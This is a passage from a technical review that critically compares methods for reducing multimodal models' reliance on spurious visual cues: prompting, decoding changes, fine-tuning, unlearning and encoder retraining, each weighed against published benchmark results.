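| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, warning | 51.6 | 56.9 | 72.2 |

GPT-4o's rise from 16.1 to 41.9 per cent overstates the benefit of the warning. The set consists of GPT-4o's errors with the direct prompt, so almost any prompt that changes its answers will raise its score. The other two models' gains of about 14 points are better evidence. The warning also outperformed step-by-step reasoning for all three models, by 14 to 17 points on the original images.

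The warning does give the model a hint about the answer, because it links the spurious features to the answer options. If a question has two options, "sunny" and "rainy", and the umbrella obviously suggests "rainy", a model can get the right answer by rejecting "rainy" without looking at the sky. But a model that always rejected the most obvious option would do badly on ordinary questions, where that option is usually right. Accuracy on those questions changed by less than two points in each model, so the models probably didn't reject the obvious option every time. The exact loss of accuracy on ordinary questions is uncertain, though, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score with the direct prompt is almost 8 points lower here than in the paper's main results.

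Yang and colleagues conclude that prompting alone is unlikely to solve the problem, because even the best score on the original images is only 11 points above guessing.

### Naming the type of cue

*MM-SPUBENCH* comes to a more hopeful conclusion. In its 2024 tests, six closed models answered the questions once in the ordinary way and once with a prompt that named the type of spurious cue, such as "background", and asked them to think step by step. These are the accuracies in per cent:

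| Model | Ordinary prompt | Cue type named, step by step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 77.2 | 81.7 | +4.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 52.1 | 54.8 | +2.7 |
| GPT-4V | 80.9 | 83.2 | +2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 78.0 | 77.1 | −0.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 74.8 | 72.1 | −2.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.1 | 47.9 | −10.1 |

When given information about the cue, three models improved and three got worse. The paper emphasises the gains of GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus, and infers that this information helps models that reason well, but GPT-4o, among the strongest models, didn't benefit.

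The largest gain and the largest loss are also doubtful. Claude 3 Opus scored 82.00 per cent on lighting with the new prompt. No number of correct answers out of the set's 53 lighting questions gives that score, but 41 out of 50 does. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fits 23 out of 48. Both models' orientation scores have the same problem. The paper seems to have left out some of their replies, perhaps because the models refused to answer or used the wrong format. If those questions were harder than average, leaving them out would have raised the scores.

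GPT-4V's gain doesn't have this problem, but GPT-4V had assigned the cue types itself when it wrote the questions, so the prompt gave it its own labels. The test also can't separate the effect of naming the cue from the effect of reasoning, because both changed at once. The required reply, a one-sentence explanation and a letter, left little room for reasoning.

### Why the three papers disagree

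The papers reach different conclusions partly because they apply different standards. Hosseini and colleagues wanted the gap between images with and without the cue to disappear, Yang and colleagues wanted high accuracy, and *MM-SPUBENCH* counts a prompt as successful when the best models improve.

The tasks also help explain the different results. A prompt that makes a model more cautious about saying "yes" reduces hallucinations but makes it miss more objects. Multiple-choice questions have no such trade-off, and a warning can help the model rule out an option. The SpuriVerse warning refers directly to the options, whereas the SpurLens prompts only mention backgrounds or cues. The models also differ, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 11B improved with the warning on SpuriVerse and barely improved when the prompt named the strongest cue.

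The published trials of the SpuriVerse warning prompt did not include the matching pictures that lack the cue. Testing the warning on those pictures would show whether it reduces reliance on the cue or just improves answers in general.

### Models that reason and zoom

Training a model to reason before it answers does not seem to replace the warning. On SpuriVerse's generated images, o3 and o4-mini scored about 50 per cent with the ordinary prompt, below all three of the older or smaller models that had received the warning.

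Newer models can also crop and enlarge parts of an image while they reason, an approach that OpenAI's o3 made popular. A crop of the hydrant would leave out most of the background, whether street or living room. The 2026 tests of this ability mostly concern small details in crowded images, so they give only indirect evidence about spurious cues.

*ZoomGain* (2026) reports that accuracy rose by 44 to 48 points when four models received a close-up of the relevant region along with the full image. Some of the errors on full images seem to come from associations. For one picture, nearly all of 56 answers (from 28 models in two languages) named the hockey equipment brand Bauer, when the correct answer was the National Hockey League logo. But the researchers chose the close-ups themselves, while a model that zooms has to find the relevant region.

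The benefit of cropping may also come more from enlargement than from removing the background. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on two benchmarks, always keeping the original image in the input. Accuracy was 63.4 and 46.6 per cent with direct reasoning. Adding crops at their original size raised it to 68.8 and 52.2 per cent, and enlarging them raised it to 81.2 and 59.7. Adding only the crops' metadata, without any picture, gave 70.6 and 49.9 per cent, about the same as the unenlarged crops, although the paper suggests that crops help by reducing irrelevant background.

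A spurious cue could do harm by leading a model to crop the wrong region. *VisualNeedle* (2026) replaced the crops that two models had requested with random ones that avoided the target. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 10.3 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 13.3 per cent, below the 14.3 and 16.3 per cent they scored without a cropping tool. A model that associates hydrants with kerbs might likewise crop the kerb and miss a hydrant elsewhere in the picture.

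Some zooming models also choose an answer before they zoom. In an example from *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026), a model guesses the colour of a man's backpack from the full image, where it can't make out the details, then zooms in and "confirms" the guess. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) cites several studies in which most of the improvement from training models to use such tools did not come from the images the tools returned. The *VisualNeedle* results, however, suggest that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro use their crops, at least when the full image is not enough to answer the question.

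### SAGE: choosing a prompt for each image

CLIP-type classifiers also depend on wording, because they compare the image with a sentence for each class. SAGE, a method that Ye and colleagues published in November 2025, chooses the wording separately for each image. It starts from 80 templates, such as "a photo of a [class]", and fills in every class name. For each template T it then calculates a separation score,

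σ(T) = maxᵢ cos(v, uᵢ) − minᵢ cos(v, uᵢ)

where v is the image vector, uᵢ is the text vector for class i with that template, and cos is the cosine similarity. SAGE keeps the template with the highest score and classifies the image with it. It can also average the similarities over several of the best templates, but using only one usually worked best.

Suppose the image shows a waterbird in a forest. With one template, the similarities are 0.24 for "waterbird" and 0.25 for "landbird", a separation of 0.01. With another, they are 0.27 and 0.22, a separation of 0.05. SAGE uses the second template and gets the right answer. But if the wording of a third template emphasized the forest and gave 0.21 and 0.28, a separation of 0.07, SAGE would select that template and get the answer wrong. The separation measures the classifier's confidence, which can come from the background.

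In practice the rule helped more often than not. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five CLIP-type models.

| Choice of template | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 36.7 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 81.1 |
| One at random | 40.1 | 87.8 | 74.9 | 79.8 |
| All 80 together | 36.2 | 89.7 | 73.2 | 80.2 |
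| SAGE | 44.9 | 88.9 | 80.6 | 83.4 |

On Waterbirds, a random template gave about 3 of the 8 points that SAGE added to worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, the whole improvement came from the selection rule. The results also vary between models. SAGE raised the worst-group accuracy of CLIP's ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds from 27.6 to 47.8 per cent, which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two classes. For CLIP's ResNet-50, SAGE did worse than a random template (41.3 against 45.8 per cent).

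Ye and colleagues did not test SAGE on a full MLLM, and it would not transfer directly, because an MLLM doesn't compare the image with a fixed list of sentences. The nearest equivalent would be to ask the same question in many wordings and keep the most confident answer, but that answer could just as easily be a hallucination.

### Removing a cue from the image vector

Another approach leaves the prompt alone and edits the encoder's output. If a direction d in the vector space represents the cue, the simplest edit removes the part of the image vector v that lies along it:

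v′ = v − (v · d) d

Here d has length 1 and v · d measures how strongly the image contains the cue. For CLIP, one can estimate d by subtracting the text vector for "a photo of water" from the one for "a photo of land" and scaling the result to length 1. The edit changes the match with a class sentence u to

u · v′ = u · v − (v · d)(u · d)

For example, an image of a waterbird on land might match "landbird" at 0.27 and "waterbird" at 0.24. If v · d is 0.3, and u · d is 0.2 for "landbird" and −0.1 for "waterbird", the edit lowers the match with "landbird" to 0.21 and raises "waterbird" to 0.27, which corrects the answer. But if the direction also carries information about the birds themselves, such as webbed feet, the edit removes that too.

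Ye and colleagues compared SAGE with RoboShot and TIE*, two methods of this kind that are more elaborate. RoboShot asks a language model which features are spurious and which are essential for a task, and adjusts the image vectors accordingly. TIE* uses prompts about a known cue to infer which images contain it, then removes the cue's influence from those images' vectors. The accuracies are again percentages averaged over the five CLIP-type models.

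| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 36.7 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 81.1 |
| RoboShot | 41.5 | 71.4 | 79.5 | 84.4 |
| TIE* | 38.4 | 84.3 | 69.8 | 76.7 |

RoboShot's improvement on Waterbirds came with a drop of almost 13 points in average accuracy. TIE* raised the worst-group accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds from 27.5 to 55.8 per cent, compared with 46.0 for SAGE. However, it lowered the worst-group accuracy of AltCLIP, another CLIP-type model, from 37.2 to 21.0 per cent. The developers of a competing method ran these comparisons, and more careful tuning might have given better results.

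These tests, too, cover only CLIP-type classifiers. Editing is harder in an MLLM such as LLaVA-1.5, which receives hundreds of patch vectors from a layer before the one that CLIP matches with text. A direction taken from CLIP's text encoder has no obvious meaning in that earlier layer, so researchers would have to estimate the cue's direction from images with and without the cue. They would also have to decide when to apply the edit, because for some questions the street is the core feature. The edits in *When Language Overwrites Vision* worked inside MLLMs, but they removed general directions learned from text rather than the direction of one cue.

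### Subtracting the answers to a noisy image

Contrastive decoding changes how an MLLM chooses each word. Normally, the model gives every possible next token a score z and converts the scores into probabilities. In the visual version of the method, the model also processes a noisy copy of the image,

X* = √a · X + √(1 − a) · ε

where X is the original, ε is random noise and a is the share of the original signal that remains. The final score for a token y after question Q is

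score(y) = (1 + α) z(y | X, Q) − α z(y | X*, Q)

with α usually set to 1. The idea is that a model which can't see much will fall back on what it expects, so subtracting those scores should leave what the image itself supports.

A simplified model shows why this may not help with cues that come through the encoder. Let the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" be h + s + p, where h is the contribution of the hydrant, s that of the street and p that of the language model's expectations. If the noise hides both hydrant and street, only p remains in the noisy copy, and the method gives

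(1 + α)(h + s + p) − αp = (1 + α)(h + s) + p

The language model's prior now counts for less, but the weight on the street rises as much as the weight on the hydrant. If there is no hydrant (h = 0), and s = 2 and p = −1, the margin for the wrong answer "yes" grows from 1 to 3.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested the method on full MLLMs with POPE, the set of questions about whether an object is in a picture. POPE chooses the absent objects at random, from the most common objects, or from those that often accompany the objects in the picture. The last version, called adversarial, comes closest to a test of spurious cues. Half of the questions have the answer "yes", so perception accuracy (PA) and the hallucination rate (HR) follow from the published figures:

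PA = accuracy + share of "yes" answers − 50

HR = share of "yes" answers − accuracy + 50

The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO photographs, in per cent, without and with visual contrastive decoding.

| Absent objects | Accuracy | PA | HR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.1 → 88.6 | 76.3 → 85.0 | 2.1 → 7.8 |
| Common | 85.8 → 86.2 | 76.2 → 85.0 | 4.6 → 12.6 |
| Adversarial | 83.6 → 81.9 | 76.2 → 85.0 | 9.0 → 21.2 |

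A method meant to reduce hallucinations more than doubled them, but accuracy rose on two versions of the test because the model found more of the objects that were present. Yin and colleagues explain that the model mostly answered "no" to noisy images, so subtracting its scores for those images pushed it towards "yes". They got similar or better accuracy with a crude rule that changed every close decision to "yes", including 89.6 per cent on the random version.

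They also traced some of the apparent gains to a filter that usually accompanies contrastive decoding. The filter discards any token less than a tenth as probable as the most likely token. If "no" has a probability of 91.2 per cent and "yes" 8.8, it removes "yes". This improves on sampling tokens according to their probabilities, but greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token, achieves the same improvement without any contrast.

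Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, confirmed both findings. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the noisy-image method pushed 96.5 per cent of hallucinated "yes" answers further towards "yes", and it pushed correct "yes" answers by about the same amount. They also measured the share of image descriptions that mention at least one absent object, in per cent:

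| Model | Random sampling | Visual contrastive decoding | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.4 | 57.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.2 | 28.8 | 22.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 33.5 | 33.5 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding was best for every model. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast in LLaVA-1.5-7B with random numbers of similar size, the share fell from 57.2 to 51.4 per cent, so the contrast had contributed nothing useful.

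*Mask What Matters* (2026) lists other versions of the method, which use misleading instructions, changed versions of the model's own caption, or images retrieved from a database. For spurious cues, it might be better to hide the hydrant and keep its surroundings. In the simplified model, the altered copy then has the margin s + p, and the result is (1 + α)h + s + p, so only the hydrant's own contribution is amplified. This could help a model find a hydrant in a living room. With h = 1, s = −3 and p = 0, the answer would change from "no" to "yes" once α exceeded 2. But it would not stop a model from inventing a hydrant on an empty street, because there would be no hydrant to hide and the two images would be the same.

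## Corrections that change the training

Prompts and decoding rules don't change the associations a model has learned. Further training of the image encoder, the connector or the language model can change them, but it can also teach the model new ones.

### Fine-tuning on SpuriVerse

Yang and colleagues used SpuriVerse, their set of 124 spurious correlations, to test whether training on some correlations helps a model with others. They trained on 70 per cent of the correlations, used 10 per cent to pick the best version of the trained model, and tested it on the remaining 20 per cent. All images of a correlation went into the same set, so a model tested on umbrellas in sunshine had never trained on them. They did this for five random divisions and averaged the results. Each test set has 25 original images and 250 generated ones.

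They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama 3.2 11B with LoRA, which freezes a network's weights and trains small matrices added to them. They applied LoRA to both the vision and language layers. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the held-out correlations and on ordinary questions.

| Training data | Qwen, original | Qwen, generated | Qwen, ordinary | Llama, original | Llama, generated | Llama, ordinary |
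|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 41.9 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 39.2 | 73.4 |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4 | 38.2 | 79.8 | 48.8 | 51.4 | 71.2 |
| Original images | 45.6 | 45.1 | 81.4 | 59.2 | 60.5 | 66.5 |
| Generated images with the cue | 78.4 | 75.6 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 79.1 | 56.8 |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 64.8 | 64.6 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 68.9 | 64.7 |

Training on the generated images more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on unfamiliar correlations, from 35.2 to 78.4 per cent, and raised Llama's from 41.6 to 80.0. Training on the same number of ordinary questions did little for Llama and nothing for Qwen, so practice with the question format can't explain the gains. The original images helped less than the generated ones, but each training set had only about 87 of them, compared with roughly 870 generated images.

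The correction lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14.0 points for Qwen and 16.6 for Llama. Qwen would therefore answer more questions correctly overall only if more than about a quarter of them were like those in SpuriVerse. Adding ordinary questions to the training data roughly halved the loss and kept about 70 to 80 per cent of the gain on SpuriVerse, which lowers that share for Qwen to between a fifth and a sixth.

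In another trial, Yang and colleagues kept the amount of training data constant and varied the share of correlations it covered from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of 20. They filled the rest of the data with ordinary questions. As the share rose, both models got better on the held-out correlations and worse on ordinary questions.

### A general skill or another shortcut?

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring shortcuts and paying attention to the whole scene. They say performance on ordinary questions fell because models normally rely partly on shortcuts to answer them. That is plausible, since context often points to the right answer.

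But the training data contain a new shortcut. In the generated images, the option that the cue suggests is always wrong, so a model could learn to reject the most obvious option, as it might when given the warning prompt.

The results don't fit a crude version of this rule, in which the model rejects whatever answer it would have given before. Qwen could then be right only where its old answer was wrong, so it could score at most 64.8 per cent on the original images and 18.8 per cent on ordinary questions. It scored 78.4 and 67.2 per cent.

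A more selective rule fits much better. Random guessing scores 40.7 per cent on SpuriVerse, which is what one would expect if about 63 per cent of the questions had two options and the rest had four. On a question with two options, rejecting the one that the cue suggests always gives the right answer. On a question with four, it leaves a one-in-three guess. A model that did only this would score

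0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 1/3 = 0.75

or 75 per cent, close to the results of both trained models. The rule would also explain the loss on ordinary questions, where the obvious option is usually right. The largest category in SpuriVerse, "visual predominance", would make such a rule easy to learn, because the wrong answer there describes whatever is most conspicuous.

Qwen scores 67.2 per cent on ordinary questions, so it doesn't reject the obvious option every time. It must have some way of selecting when to reject it, and the more accurate that selection is, the more the rule resembles the skill that Yang and colleagues have in mind.

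It would be useful to test the trained models on pictures of someone with an umbrella in the rain. A model that relies on the sky would answer "rainy", while one that avoids the obvious option would answer "sunny". The published results don't include such pictures, or the trained models' scores on the matching pictures without the cue.

### Unlearning the link between object and background

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* trains a model to keep some answers and give up others. Its method, PURGE, sorts pictures into a "retain" set and a "forget" set in one of three ways:

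- PURGE-D cuts the object out of the photograph. The object alone goes into the retain set and the background alone into the forget set.
- PURGE-H compares the model's yes/no answers with the labels, on original photographs and on copies with the object removed. Correct answers go into the retain set and errors into the forget set.
- PURGE-M finds a cue for each object with the SpurLens procedure. Pictures with the object but not the cue, such as a boat without water, go into the retain set. Pictures with the cue but not the object go into the forget set.

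The simplest training objective raises the probability of the retained answers and lowers that of the answers to forget. Nothing limits how far it pushes the second group, which can damage the model. The most successful objective, negative preference optimization, compares the model with a copy from before the training:

loss = −E[log P(y | retain)] + (2/β) E[log(1 + (P(y | forget) / P₀(y | forget))^β)]

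Here P is the current probability of an answer y, P₀ its original probability, and E an average over the set. The pressure on an answer weakens as its probability falls. With β = 0.1, the value in the paper, it weakens slowly, and about two thirds of the initial pressure remains when the probability has dropped to a thousandth of its original value.

For each model, the training used about 8,000 pictures to retain and 8,000 to forget, all from COCO. The image encoder stayed frozen. Training changed the connector and the language model's LoRA matrices in LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, but only the LoRA matrices in Qwen3.5-9B. The table gives the results of PURGE-M before and after training. All values are percentages except CAC, which is the drop in accuracy on Causal-HalBench, in percentage points, when an image generator replaces a related object.

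| Model | Worst-group accuracy | Descriptions with an absent object | CAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 32.0 → 60.1 | 41.2 → 11.3 | 4.5 → 1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.3 → 62.8 | 32.4 → 9.6 | 3.5 → 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.5 → 59.2 | 36.2 → 20.7 | 5.1 → 3.2 |

On *MM-SPUBENCH*, Qwen3-VL's score rose from 73.8 to 88.7 per cent and Qwen3.5's from 60.1 to 64.3 per cent. LLaVA's score rose from 59.7 per cent, but the paper gives two different figures for its final score, 71.9 and 78.3 per cent.

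These are large improvements, but they may have little to do with spurious cues. The paper also reports accuracy for the four combinations of object and cue on 6,332 COCO training photographs, from which one can calculate the Spurious Gaps in percentage points:

| Model | Recognition gap | Hallucination gap |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 8 → 6 | 13 → 11 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5 → 7 | 12 → 12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −1 → −3 | 11 → 10 |

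The gaps hardly changed, because the models improved at recognising objects and at rejecting absent ones by about as much with the cue as without it. Editing the picture raised LLaVA's error rate on contextual objects by about a fifth both before the training (from 19.8 to 24.3 per cent) and after it (from 8.7 to 10.4 per cent). The drop in CAC therefore may not show reduced reliance on cues either, although it looks like better evidence than the gaps.

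In PURGE-M's training data, the right answer is "yes" whenever the cue is absent and "no" whenever it is present, so a model could learn to deny that there is a boat because it sees water. The results rule out this outcome, because LLaVA's accuracy on pictures with both object and cue rose from 60 to 83 per cent.

The scores before training are surprisingly low. LLaVA-1.6 reported the object in 55 per cent of the pictures with neither object nor cue, whereas Hosseini and colleagues measured 2.7 per cent for LLaVA-1.6 on COCO pictures without the cue. On POPE, the published figures imply that before training the model reported 20 per cent of the absent objects chosen at random but none of the adversarial ones, which should be harder to reject. Something in the test set-up may have lowered these scores, and the training may have corrected that problem as well as any bias. On the adversarial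 version, training raised the share of objects LLaVA found from 55 to 92 per cent, but also raised its hallucination rate from 0 to about 6 per cent.

The reported side effects are small. On *MM-SPUBENCH*, only 18 of LLaVA's 2,400 answers changed from right to wrong. Its descriptions also mentioned more of the objects that were present, so it didn't avoid hallucinations by saying less. But the paper tests only hallucination and spurious cues, not general VQA, where the SpuriVerse training lowered performance.

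Changing the connector seems to matter for the improvement. When only the language model changed, LLaVA mentioned absent objects in 29.1 per cent of its descriptions, against 11.3 per cent when the connector changed too. *When Language Overwrites Vision* also intervenes at the connector, removing the main directions of text variation from its output during fine-tuning so that the language model has to learn without them. It reports fewer hallucinations as a result.

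### Separate experts for image and text

Wu, Huang and Wu (2025), in *Beyond Spurious Signals*, apply a similar idea to detecting sarcasm and classifying sentiment in tweets with pictures. In the sarcasm data, the word "weather" and pictures of ceramic mugs appear unusually often in sarcastic tweets, so a model may learn to treat either as a sign of sarcasm.

The method first makes two reduced copies of each tweet. For the text, a language model identifies the words that carry the meaning and masks them. For the picture, the software finds the regions to which an MLLM pays most attention when it describes the image, and masks those. What remains should be context only. The simplest correction subtracts the predictions for the two copies from the prediction for the full tweet:

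p̃ = p₀ − α pᵢ − β pₜ

where p₀ is the original prediction, pᵢ and pₜ are the predictions from the picture's context and the text's context, and α and β come from a search on validation data.

The full method builds this into the training of three experts, each a separately adapted copy of the MLLM. A general expert trains on the original tweets. The image expert also trains on masked pictures with the wrong label ŷ, to minimise

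−log P(y | image, text) − log P(ŷ | image context)

and the text expert does the same with masked text. A router, a small classifier built on CLIP, then decides for each tweet whether to add the image expert, the text expert, both or neither to the general one.

Training on the wrong labels creates the same problem as the SpuriVerse training. If a mug is unrelated to sarcasm, the best prediction for a picture of a mug alone is a 50 per cent probability of sarcasm. Training the model to give the wrong label teaches it to treat the mug as evidence for the opposite label.

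The gains are small. Over five runs, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 86.7 to 88.4 per cent on sarcasm and from 69.8 to 72.1 per cent on sentiment. InternVL2.5-4B gained 1.1 and 0.8 points respectively. Training and inference both take about three times as much compute as they do for the ordinary model. A single model trained with the masked examples reached 88.1 per cent on sarcasm with almost no extra compute, so the experts and the router added only 0.3 points there. Adding only the image expert to the ordinary Qwen model raised its sarcasm accuracy by 0.4 points, to 87.1 per cent, which is little more than the variation between runs.

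The test data may be part of the reason. Wu and colleagues use the standard test sets, where mugs presumably accompany sarcasm about as often as in training, so a model that stops using the mug may score only slightly better, or even worse. A test set with the correlation removed or reversed would show the benefit more clearly, as worst-group accuracy does for Waterbirds.

The router also rarely uses the experts. Of the 154 tweets in the sarcasm test that should have gone to the image expert, it sent 10. It classified 93 per cent of all tweets as needing no correction. With a perfect router, Qwen's accuracy would be 92.4 per cent, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign of the method's potential. But the perfect router's choice depends on the probability of the correct label under each version of the tweet, so it in effect has information about the answer that no real router could have.

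The rule for choosing tweets is questionable too. It counts a context as harmful if the model gives the correct label a clearly lower probability from the context alone than from the full tweet. A model that relies on the tweet's meaning should show this drop, because masking removes that meaning.

### RaVL and the regions of an image

An earlier method, *RaVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024), changes the image encoder itself, although not inside an MLLM. The paper studies CLIP-type models fine-tuned on small, specialised collections. If most butterflies in such a collection sit on flowers, the model may match the word "butterfly" to the flower.

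RaVL first looks for the responsible part of the image:

1. It divides each labelled test image into regions, computes a vector for each region, and groups similar regions, such as all the flowers.
2. For each group, it takes misclassified images from classes on which the model does worse when the region is present. It then counts how often a region from this group matches the wrong class best. It drops groups for which this share is below a quarter.
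3. It ranks the remaining groups by the difference in accuracy between images with and without the region, giving more weight to differences that rest on enough images of both kinds.

The second stage fine-tunes the model again with a loss that treats the regions separately. Write R for the regions of an image outside the suspicious group and y for its class. The first new term is

−log( m(R, y) / (Σ m(R, y′) + P) )

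where m is an exponential function of the highest similarity between any region in R and a class name, the sum runs over the class names in the batch, and P penalises similarity between the suspicious regions and the classes with which they correlate. Matching "butterfly" to the insect lowers the loss, and matching it to the flower raises it. A second term requires the class name to match the image's own regions better than regions from images of other classes and all suspicious regions. Both terms join the ordinary CLIP loss.

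To test RaVL, Varma and colleagues fine-tuned 654 models to have known spurious correlations, using images of digits and clothes with added red rectangles, as well as COCO photographs. On average, 62 per cent of RaVL's ten top-ranked regions showed the planted cue. The 191 per cent improvement reported in the paper is over a random ordering, the closest alternative, which scored 21 per cent. RaVL also received the correct outlines of the regions in this test.

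The table gives accuracy in per cent for the 106 COCO-based models in which RaVL had found the cue most reliably.

| Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.6 | 31.0 |
| Fine-tuning with rare combinations repeated | 66.7 | 37.7 |
| RaVL | 70.2 | 40.8 |

RaVL's reported 8.2 per cent gain in worst-group accuracy is relative and amounts to 3.1 points over the second-best method. Unlike the SpuriVerse training, RaVL also improved average accuracy. The PURGE paper compares its MLLMs' results with figures of 70.2 and 40.8 for RaVL, but these come from different images and models, so the comparison means little.

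PURGE also improves CLIP itself. On Waterbirds, using it to train the image encoder and a classifier on top raised worst-group accuracy from 44.9 to 79.6 per cent, while average accuracy stayed at about 91. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 77.1 per cent on the worst group but lowered the average to 81.3. Training can thus make an encoder less dependent on a known cue, but neither study put the corrected encoder into an MLLM.

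### Retraining the encoder of an MLLM

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*, paired each image with one correct caption and 27 false ones. GPT-4 wrote the false captions by adding absent objects to the correct caption or by removing or altering its details. Some of the added objects often occur with the objects in the picture, so this partly tests spurious cues. The CLIP encoder used in LLaVA-1.5 gave the correct caption the highest score only 23.3 per cent of the time.

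Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on 16,000 such images. They added the false captions to the CLIP loss and required the correct caption to score higher than each false one by a fixed margin:

max(0, margin − s(correct) + s(false))

where s is the similarity to the image. Another term of the same form kept the altered captions above the captions of unrelated images, because most of their content is still right. The encoder's score rose from 23.3 to 88.8 per cent.

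Retraining LLaVA-1.5 with the new encoder raised its score from 80.2 to 83.2 on a hallucination test with images from NoCaps, a collection with objects that COCO lacks. This improvement was far smaller than the encoder's. One reason may be that the fine-tuned CLIP learned to recognise the style of GPT-4's false captions, which does not help LLaVA. Another may be that the original encoder's patch vectors already contained most of the necessary information.

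*Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?* (2025) criticises the use of CLIP's similarity scores to trace hallucinations to the encoder. It concludes that the encoder's limits alone are not necessarily the cause.

Adding encoders has also produced modest gains. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) combines CLIP with five other encoders, including DINOv2. With a small Llama 3.2 language model, accuracy on POPE rose from 87.7 per cent with CLIP alone to 88.7 with all six encoders, and to 89.5 with the paper's method of combining them. *PLANE* (2026) keeps a single encoder but adds three sets of LoRA matrices to it, for objects, attributes and relations. A small network weights their outputs according to the user's question. This could in principle let the encoder treat the street as background for one question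 and as the subject for another. The paper reports fewer hallucinations, but its tests don't compare pictures with and without a spurious cue.

Other studies suggest that the encoder may not always be the right part to train. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025), a study of gender bias, trained one part of a model at a time on data meant to remove the bias. In CLIP, training the image encoder alone eliminated the measured gap between men and women on one test, while training the text encoder alone left a gap of 0.05. In PaliGemma 2, an MLLM, training the text side alone reduced the gap to 0.01, and the paper concludes that text was the main source of bias there. The best part to train in CLIP may therefore not be the best part to train in an MLLM with a CLIP-type encoder, though gender bias may also differ from reliance on backgrounds.

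*Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) trained LLaVA-NeXT with the image encoder frozen. The model's general performance fell noticeably, but its tendency to answer from language patterns instead of the image developed in almost the same way. Training the encoder evidently helps general performance, but doesn't by itself prevent this bias.

Retraining is another obstacle. Replacing CLIP with an improved version means aligning the new encoder with the language model and repeating the instruction training, as *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out. The paper therefore also tries to train the language model to make better use of the details in the existing encoder's vectors.

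None of these studies measures an MLLM's Spurious Gap before and after retraining only its image encoder. The result for LLaVA-1.5 comes closest, but its test doesn't separate spurious cues from other causes of hallucination, and the rest of the model was also retrained with the new encoder.

Rerunning the SpuriVerse experiment with the language layers frozen could fill this gap with fairly little work. Yang and colleagues trained both the vision layers and the language layers, but the training settings have a separate switch for each. Freezing the language layers would make the encoder adapt to the existing language model, which would avoid a new round of alignment. One run on the generated images takes about three hours on a single H100 processor, and the matching pictures without the cue already exist.
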